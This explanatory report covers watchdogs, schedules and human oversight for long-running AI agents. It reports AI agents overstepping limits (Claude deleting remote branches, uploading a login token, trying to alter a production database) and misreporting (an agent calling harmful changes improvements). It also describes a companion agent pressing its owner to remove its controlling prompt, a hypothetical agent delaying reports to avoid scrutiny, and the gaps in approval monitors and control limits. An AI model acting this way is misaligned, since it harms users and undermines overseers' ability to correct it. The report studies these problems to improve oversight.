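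A harness can also remove the problem by killing runs. *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) explains that the difficulty depends on having no limit on time. If the harness ends every run after an hour, a run that is still silent after an hour is dead because the harness has killed it. Chandra and Toueg mention an older system, Isis, which similarly forced any wrongly suspected process to crash. When OpenClaw ends an overlong job, it also clears the session so that waiting messages don't get stuck behind it. In sepher's logs, such a limit ended 3 of 806 runs. The drawback is that the harness sometimes kills a run that would have finished.

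Gosmar and colleagues propose a heartbeat that can include a counter, which the agent raises after each step, such as a model call or a tool call. If heartbeats continue but the counter doesn't change while a task is in progress, the server marks the agent as stalled. A task waiting for human approval doesn't count as stalled. The heartbeat should also come from the agent's main loop, because a separate part of the program could continue to send it while the main loop is stuck. However, an agent that repeats the same useless tool call would still raise the counter.

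### When the timer dies with the session

A watchdog matters most when the timer is part of the session it has to wake, because the timer can stop along with the session. Under Claude Code's rules, a loop that depends on such a timer can be lost even when the session survives.

Suppose a self-paced loop runs in a background session and its next wake-up is due at 14:20. The computer restarts at 14:10, and the session's process isn't running again until 14:30. *Claude Code Agent View*, an independent summary of the feature, describes how background sessions stop when the computer shuts down but can restart from where they were. The loop, however, has ended because its wake-up came due while the process was down. The transcript shows a notice, but the user sees it only after opening the session, and must then reply to ask Claude to continue.

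If the process had restarted by 14:15, before the wake-up was due, the loop would presumably have continued. Loops with short delays are therefore more at risk. A ten-minute outage that starts at a random point in an hour-long delay has a one in six chance of covering the wake-up. If the delay is ten minutes or less, the outage always covers the wake-up and the loop ends.

A self-paced loop can also be lost when a user closes a session and resumes it later, because Claude Code restores unexpired recurring jobs but not self-paced loops. The resumed session responds normally when the user types, but the loop will never wake it again.

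A user of Cursor, another coding tool, reported a similar fault on its forum in *Agent background shell for monitored loops dies before first sleep interval fires*. The user found that the background program holding the timer died within minutes, so any loop with a longer interval looked ready but never ran.

An outside scheduler avoids these losses but can still miss failures. sepher's program normally records how each run ended, but if an earlier run of the same job is still going, or if the command contains an error, it exits without running the job or recording the failure. The scheduler also never reads the records, so it starts the next run on time whether or not the last one failed.

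Keeping the timer in the session can also make failures easier to notice. */loop and ScheduleWakeup vs fragile LaunchAgents* (2026), a set of notes for a single user, points out that when a loop breaks in an open session, the person using the session can see it. That user's outside trigger for a daily language lesson had failed two days in a row while its status still read "success". The advantage depends on somebody watching, and for runs at six in the morning the same notes recommend an outside schedule.

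### 182 failed runs under a healthy scheduler

In late October 2026, one operator had four agents on a single machine, with 24 scheduled runs a day between them. On October 24, the AI provider behind three of them began rejecting every request because the account had reached a usage cap. By November 2, 182 runs had failed and those three agents hadn't completed any. The fourth lost three runs to the same cap, then used a second provider and completed 28 runs.

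Nobody noticed the outage for nine days. The scheduler started every run on time, and a small monitoring program on the same scheduler, which didn't use a model, ran successfully every half hour. The agents' usual email reports stopped, but nobody reacted. An agent discovered the outage by reading the scheduler's database during the first run after the provider accepted requests again. Three days later, the cap caused a second outage, in which 16 runs failed over 20 hours.

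The only account of this comes from an AI agent on that machine, and the scheduler deletes its records after about two weeks, so the account is weak evidence of how common such outages are. But the mechanism is simple and could affect any scheduled agent. Anthropic also rejects cloud task runs at the usage limit, unless the organization has agreed to pay for extra use.

The fixed-interval scheduler kept starting runs despite the failures, which hid the outage but let the agent resume work once the provider recovered. The first successful run also published a piece of work that an earlier run had left unfinished. A self-paced loop would probably have stopped on the first day, because a model that can't respond can't schedule its next wake-up.

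### Why the signal should come last

In each run, the scheduler fires, the process starts, the model answers, the agent does the work, and ideally something checks the result. A signal can confirm only the stages before it. In the October outage, each run died about four seconds after it started, when the provider rejected the model call. A watchdog would have received 182 signals if the runs had sent them at the start, and none if they had sent them after the work. A run should therefore send its "all is well" signal only after the result has been checked.

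Operators of ordinary scheduled jobs already monitor for missing check-ins. At GitLab, a scheduled job sends a check-in when it finishes successfully, and an alert goes out if none arrives within a set time.

Finishing a run is weaker evidence that the work was done for an agent than for an ordinary program. Anthropic's cloud tasks list a run as "Succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, even if a blocked connection kept Claude from doing the work. The blocked connection appears only in the transcript. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes more generally that standard health checks can confirm that a program responded but not that its answer was right.

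AgentKit Works' *Why does my scheduled AI agent report success but do nothing?*, a vendor's account of its own agents, describes three jobs that reported success for days while writing nothing. The company now has each job name the file it must produce, and suggests a script that compares the file before and after the run and reports a failure if it hasn't changed. Two jobs also ran six and twelve hours late but recorded their scheduled times, so a watchdog counting from those records would start from the wrong time.

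Simple checks of this kind can work better than elaborate ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested programs that look for unusual patterns in an agent's tool calls, timing and confidence. These programs missed runs that the agent had quietly abandoned, while a basic check for completion caught all seven. Seven cases is a small sample, but the result is plausible because a run that simply stops has few odd patterns to detect.

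A file check doesn't suit every job, because an agent watching a healthy server has nothing to produce. The agent could still record what it checked, such as the time of the newest log entry. The harness can then compare this record with the log, which is useful because agents also mistake stagnation for progress. If the newest entry is from yesterday, either the server or the check has a problem.

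A second signal at the start of each run still helps find the cause. If neither signal arrives, the wake-up probably never fired. If only the start signal arrives, the run died or is taking too long. Sentry's *Crons Troubleshooting* similarly separates missed, timed-out and failed check-ins, and OpenClaw's history records separately whether a job ran, whether its result reached the user and whether it completed the whole request. The start signal also allows an earlier alarm. If the hourly job should start at exactly 10:00, a watchdog can raise the alarm within a minute or so if the start signal is missing, instead of waiting until 10:12 for the result.

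The watchdog should run on a different machine from the agents. After the October outage, the operator added an hourly script that reads the scheduler's records and sends an email if three runs have failed within three hours. On the data from that outage, the script would have sent the email four hours after the first failure. But the script depends on the same scheduler as the agents, so it can't send an email if the scheduler or the machine stops.

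*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes an agent-run laboratory camera that photographs developing fruit flies. In a similar failure, 51 hours of data were lost. The camera program took its pictures through a live-video service. Somebody stopped that service while working on something else, and nothing restarted it. The researchers then gave the camera its own supervised program and a regular "still operating" message, so a missing message serves as the alarm. In a later 26-day run, the camera kept taking pictures during the 11 days the agent was logged out.

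That design works only if somebody notices a missing message, and the nine days without report emails suggest that people often don't. A program should check for the message instead and alert a person when it doesn't arrive. That program can also fail. For example, Sentry switches off all of a customer's monitors at the start of a billing period if the budget doesn't cover them. An owner can test the alarm by occasionally skipping a run on purpose.

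### Restarting a stalled agent

A watchdog can also restart the agent. Park and Choi describe a separate scheduler that checks when the last session was active and, only during set hours, restarts it if it has been quiet for longer than normal. With self-pacing, that threshold has to be longer than the delay the agent chose, or the scheduler will wake agents that are sleeping as planned.

Restarting a crashed agent doesn't help while the cause remains, but the cause may go away. *Wactorz* (2026), a system whose agents write their own code, increases the wait between restarts after repeated crashes, first to minutes and finally to an hour, but never stops retrying. Outages usually end, and an agent it stopped restarting would stay down until somebody noticed. With this rule, the three agents in the October outage would have resumed within about an hour of the provider's recovery. Wactorz doesn't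 retry code that fails to compile, because it would fail the same way again, and reports it to the user instead.

The greater danger is restarting an agent that was only slow, since two copies may then do the same work. *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, treats an agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeats. It hands over an unfinished task only with a new lease, which is a permission to act that can expire. If the first agent is still running and sends a command under its expired lease, the system rejects it, so a wrong guess wastes some work but doesn't cause the same command to be carried out twice.

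A mistaken wake-up does much less harm when the agent is only asleep. If the harness allows only one run at a time, waking the agent too early just adds one wake-up in which it has nothing to do. A self-paced agent could therefore also have an external timer that wakes it after, say, two hours of silence. The agent can then restart its loop if a crash ended it, or go back to sleep if the loop is still running.

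## What each schedule gives the people in charge

The owner of a long-running agent is absent for most of its runs. An *oversight opportunity* is a moment when a person can see what the agent did and change what it does next. A log the owner reads after the job ends comes too late to change what the agent does on that job, and a stop button doesn't help an owner who doesn't know there is a problem.

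The person also needs the authority to act. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the named owner of an agent's work must be able to reject it, ask for evidence, narrow its scope or let it resume. Naming someone without those powers "assigns accountability without control".

An agent's owner gets a chance to oversee its work when they read its report, which may be many wake-ups after the agent sends it. Suppose an agent that wakes every half hour deletes the wrong folder at 02:00 and reports it at 02:05. If the owner reads the report at 07:45, the agent has woken 11 more times by then.

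### How much an agent can do in one run

The interval between wake-ups limits how long the agent is idle but not what it does once awake, so frequent wake-ups alone don't make the agent safer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from an internal incident log. Claude deleted branches of code on a remote server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a production database. Actions like these can take a single command, so an agent can complete one within a single run on any schedule.

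The most an agent can do between two reviews is:

wake-ups between the reviews × actions allowed per run

Waking an agent more often increases the number of runs its owner doesn't see. If the owner checks at 17:00 and again at 09:00, an agent that wakes every half hour runs 32 times in between. An agent that wakes only once in that time may still do more damage if nothing limits the length of its run, so a useful limit has to cover both the number of runs and the length of each one.

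*KAPPA* (2026), a system whose agents check proofs in statistics papers, limits each session to at most three results. The program that starts the sessions stops when a session makes no progress. The short sessions are meant to save money, but they also limit how much work a confused agent can spoil in one session.

Springdrift, the single-agent system with its own calendar, limits how much the agent can do on its own each hour. Brady set the default at 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour, and the scheduler skips jobs once the agent reaches either limit. Over the same 16 hours, that still allows 320 cycles and 8 million tokens. An hourly budget stops a runaway loop, but it only weakly limits what the agent can do before anyone looks. It also doesn't distinguish harmful work from harmless work, and a harmful action, such as emailing the wrong customer, can use very few tokens.

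### Reports at known times

A fixed schedule makes reviews easy to plan. If the agent works at nine every morning, somebody can read its report at half past nine and correct it before the next run. If the report doesn't arrive, a person or a watchdog program can tell that something may be wrong.

Another advantage of fixed intervals is that the agent doesn't choose when people next see its work. A self-pacing agent that wrongly believes all is well can postpone its next report, and one trying to avoid scrutiny could do its work at night. These risks are hypothetical and not drawn from recorded cases.

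The main objection is that people stop reading routine reports, and a fixed clock can produce many of them. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers woke OpenClaw agents every 20 minutes to take part in an online forum, for a total of about 400 sessions per agent in a week. If an agent had sent its owner a report after each session, the owner would have received about 57 a day.

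*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests how quickly attention fades. In its experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the visible checks fail, and in two it had an error that the checks missed.

Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. Most had done some extra checking, but it was often general, such as rerunning the example they had been given.

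Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a task with a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this holds more widely, a single uneventful report may be enough to make the reader careless again. But the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The study also took place in one laboratory session, and nobody has repeated it with reports that arrive over weeks.

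Participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors before seeing their results from the first three tasks and 51% afterwards, although practice may explain part of the gain. The owner of a scheduled agent could similarly plant an occasional harmless error in a report to see whether anyone notices.

Another remedy is to send fewer messages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that each request to a person include what is at stake, a question they can answer in one line, the options with a recommendation, and the reason the system can't decide. The approach fails if engineers learn to ignore the messages.

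### Fewer reports, each with a reason

Self-pacing should produce fewer empty reports, because the agent can sleep through periods when nothing can happen. Claude Code also prints the chosen delay and the reason for it after each run, so the owner can check the agent's assumptions. If the reason is "waiting for the build to finish" and the owner knows that the build crashed, the owner can step in immediately, even during a long delay. The tool description that Park and colleagues reproduce includes a reminder to Claude that the user can interrupt sooner.

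The reason an agent gives for a delay may be wrong. Park and Choi's website agent described all its changes as improvements, although more than half achieved nothing or did harm. An agent that misjudges its work this way will also give bad reasons for its delays, and they may sound as sensible as good ones.

Anthropic designed auto mode with this risk in mind. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks Claude's actions in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations. Anthropic left the explanations out so that Claude couldn't talk the second model into a bad decision. It also found that the second model was worse at catching overeager actions when it was given both the explanations and the tool results. A person who reads only the stated reasons gets the explanations but not the actions.

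People may not read the reasons either. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped or gave up on the reasoning agents displayed because it was too long or took too much attention. One sentence per run is much easier to read than a page of reasoning, but a loop that wakes every few minutes soon fills pages with them.

An agent can wake and report on different schedules. Anthropic's guide to always-on agents treats timers and the outbox, which delivers work to the user, as separate components. An agent could therefore choose its own wake-up times during the day and still send a full report at nine each morning, with urgent problems reported immediately. This keeps the review predictable without requiring a model call every half hour.

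Some users would prefer reports triggered by events in the work. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. A timer can't detect a milestone, so such check-ins depend on the agent or on a program that monitors its progress.

### Which controls the agent can ignore

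Current loops have both kinds of limit that Feng and colleagues found, those in the code and those that exist only in a prompt.

| Control | What the harness does | What depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Escape in Claude Code, or pause and stop in Hermes | Cancels or holds the next wake-up | Nothing |
| Asking Claude to cancel a job | Deletes the job when Claude calls the tool | Calling the tool for the right job |
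| Editing loop.md | Supplies the new text at the next run | Following it |
| Claude Code's seven-day expiry | Deletes the loop after a last run | Nothing |
| Hermes's 100-run limit | Pauses the loop | Nothing |
| Hermes's separate judge | Checks each reply against the user's condition | Giving an accurate reply |
| LOOP_COMPLETE in Hermes | Ends the loop when the text appears | Writing it at the right time |
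| Springdrift's hourly caps | Skips further jobs | Nothing |
| Claude Code's rule on irreversible actions | Includes the rule in the built-in prompt | Judging what is allowed and obeying |

#### Countdowns and cancellation

Hermes shows the number of runs so far and a live countdown to the next wake-up. Claude Code lists the pending wake-up with the session's other jobs. In both, a user who is watching the screen can intervene before the next run.

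Leaving a session doesn't always stop its loop. In a Claude Code background session, pressing Ctrl+C twice closes the user's view, but a waiting self-paced loop continues unless the user presses Escape first. Hermes also continues an active loop after the user closes the desktop window, as long as the program behind it is still running. But interrupting a Hermes run with Ctrl+C pauses the whole loop. Nous Research says this ensures that "cancel actually means cancel".

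An administrator can also set an option that turns off Claude Code's scheduler. Existing jobs then stop firing, and Claude loses the tools for creating new ones.

#### New instructions

Changes to loop.md apply from the next run, so they can't stop a mistake in the current one. After a self-paced run, the agent may not read them for up to an hour. The delay is usually harmless because the agent is idle until then, but a user who wants it to act on the correction sooner has to type it into the session. The file also has no effect on loops that the user started with their own prompt.

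#### Expiry dates, run limits and budgets

An expiry date limits how long a loop runs, a run limit how many times it wakes, and a token budget how much work it does, each without restricting the other two. Before the seven-day expiry, a loop that runs once a day wakes about seven times, while a self-paced one can wake thousands of times. Hermes's limit of 100 runs lasts about 50 minutes at the shortest fixed interval, 30 seconds, and more than eight days if the agent wakes every two hours. Neither an expiry date nor a run limit restricts how much the agent does in each run, so an owner who wants a firm limit should combine them with a token budget.

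Users can change most of these limits. Setting Hermes's run limit to zero removes it, and Anthropic suggests recreating a Claude Code job before it expires if it needs to last longer. Claude can create jobs itself, so if told to keep the loop running, it could presumably recreate the job before it expires without anyone reconsidering whether the job is still needed.

Hermes's judge is a separate model that can end a loop even if the agent never reports that it is finished. It can't keep the agent from quitting too early, because LOOP_COMPLETE ends the loop without the judge's approval. The judge also relies on the agent's reply, so a false statement in the reply can lead to a wrong judgment. If the judge breaks, Hermes lets the loop continue until it reaches another stopping point. This keeps the loop from getting stuck, but leaves the run limit as the final safeguard.

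Enforced limits can also block too much. In April 2026, a bug made one of Springdrift's safety checks reject every reply, including single-word acknowledgments. By design, the agent couldn't argue its way past the check.

#### Quiet hours

Quiet hours can mean that the agent doesn't run or only that it doesn't send messages. OpenClaw skips recurring runs outside its chosen active hours. Sentient, an open-source assistant in Feng and colleagues' study, keeps running but holds its notifications until quiet hours end. In pulse, a companion agent, the wake-up timer follows a quiet mode that the user can schedule or switch on by hand.

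These are all rules in code, but they affect oversight very differently. Preventing runs at night moves the work to hours when somebody can look at it. Holding back only the messages lets the owner sleep, but the owner won't see any work the agent does overnight until morning.

Some projects rely on the model to stay quiet. GAIA, another assistant, tells a background run that started by mistake to stop without notifying the user, but no code enforces this. In dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for companions, the model has to write a "no action" marker to stay silent. Other output normally goes straight to the user's phone, so the user can get an unwanted message if the model leaves out the marker.

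#### Irreversible actions

Claude Code's built-in maintenance prompt allows pushing code or deleting something only if doing so continues something already authorized in the conversation. The rule sensibly addresses harm within one run. But it is an instruction, and a user who replaces the prompt with a loop.md file presumably removes the rule too.

Deciding what a conversation has authorized is also hard. When Anthropic tested auto mode's second model on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, the model let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorize overwriting the shared history of the code. A loop that runs for a week accumulates many old approvals that Claude could stretch in the same way.

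Enforced permissions are safer for these actions. Anthropic's apps let users decide for each action whether Claude may always take it, needs approval or may never take it. Requiring approval works badly overnight, when nobody is there to answer, so somebody needs to set an unattended agent's limits beforehand.

*KAPPA* uses a permission file that allows its own scripts and refuses everything else, including network access. A separate check inspects each write and shell command, and no agent can write outside the project. The program stops if the harness has refused commands that should have run, so that mistakes in the permissions are noticed. *Agentao* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for scheduled summaries, with few tools, a step limit and a fixed last line that confirms the result. A run without that line counts as failed.

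In auto mode, after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops Claude and asks the user how to proceed. If the session has no screen for asking, the harness ends the process.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The largest dataset, covering millions of interactions, comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

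Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This seems right for the sessions it studied, but those were interactive and their turns were short. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, and about one in a thousand lasted 45 minutes or more. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Somebody has to be present to notice these problems, so the figures don't show that people supervise overnight loops equally well.

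Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. Each question gives people a chance to oversee the agent, but only if someone is there to answer. In the same data, a group of actions described as routine health monitoring "during heartbeat checks" scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Claude assigned these scores to individual actions, so they are a rough sign that much scheduled work is independent but fairly harmless.

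Approval prompts are a weaker safeguard than they appear. Claude Code users accept 93% of them, which Anthropic links to fatigue. Most of the requests may well have been fine, but a person who almost always clicks "approve" is unlikely to read each one. Other developers have also tried to ask less often. Cursor's coding tool has a mode in which a model reviews actions, and Cursor says only about 7% of chats in that mode are interrupted at all.

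A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. While 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate.

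Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did. When an agent works at night, a log is often the only way to find out how it reached its result. The kinds of oversight the developers wanted suit scheduled agents better than the kinds they used. Sixty-five percent wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or sensitive code. Of those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it went beyond what they expected, compared with 20% of the others.

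In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 52.3% of practitioners said they check the result once the agent has finished. Checking only then is reasonable for a task with a clear end, but a loop that monitors a server for months never finishes, so its owner has to decide when to look.

In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents and found that waiting had become a separate stage of the work, alongside monitoring and review. The developers also turned advice they gave repeatedly into reusable instructions, similar to a loop.md file. Each observed task took about 40 minutes, so the study can't show how these habits hold up over a month. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight starts earlier, when they configure the agent and plan its work. Choosing a schedule and its limits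 is part of this early oversight, and may be the most important part for unattended runs.

### What owners of companion agents did

Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified AI companions, many of which woke on a timer. One participant had set up a scheduled wake-up, after which her companion searched the website of a school she had once mentioned. She knew the wake-up was programmed but felt the companion had decided what to do once awake.

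This feeling affected how much the owners wanted to see. The same woman set up an email account for her companion partly so that it could write to pen pals, who were real people, without her reading the letters. Another owner deleted much of her system prompt after her companion strongly suggested that the prompt was too controlling. Owners who see an agent as an independent partner may therefore choose to give up oversight, and the agent's requests can influence which limits remain.

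Participants also set firm limits, sometimes only after something had gone wrong. One restricted her agent to reading files after it changed some on her computer and broke its messaging connection. Another required confirmation before her agent spent money. All ten participants were women recruited on one social media platform, and nine described their agents as romantic partners. Their choices may therefore differ from those of a company that runs a server monitor.

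No published study appears to compare how well people supervise the same agent when it wakes at fixed intervals and when it sets its own pace. Such a study could have two groups of owners, one for each schedule, supervise the same month-long job with the same planted errors. It could then record how many errors each group caught, how soon, and how much the agent had done by then. For now, the case for either schedule as a means of oversight rests on arguments and on evidence from much shorter tasks.
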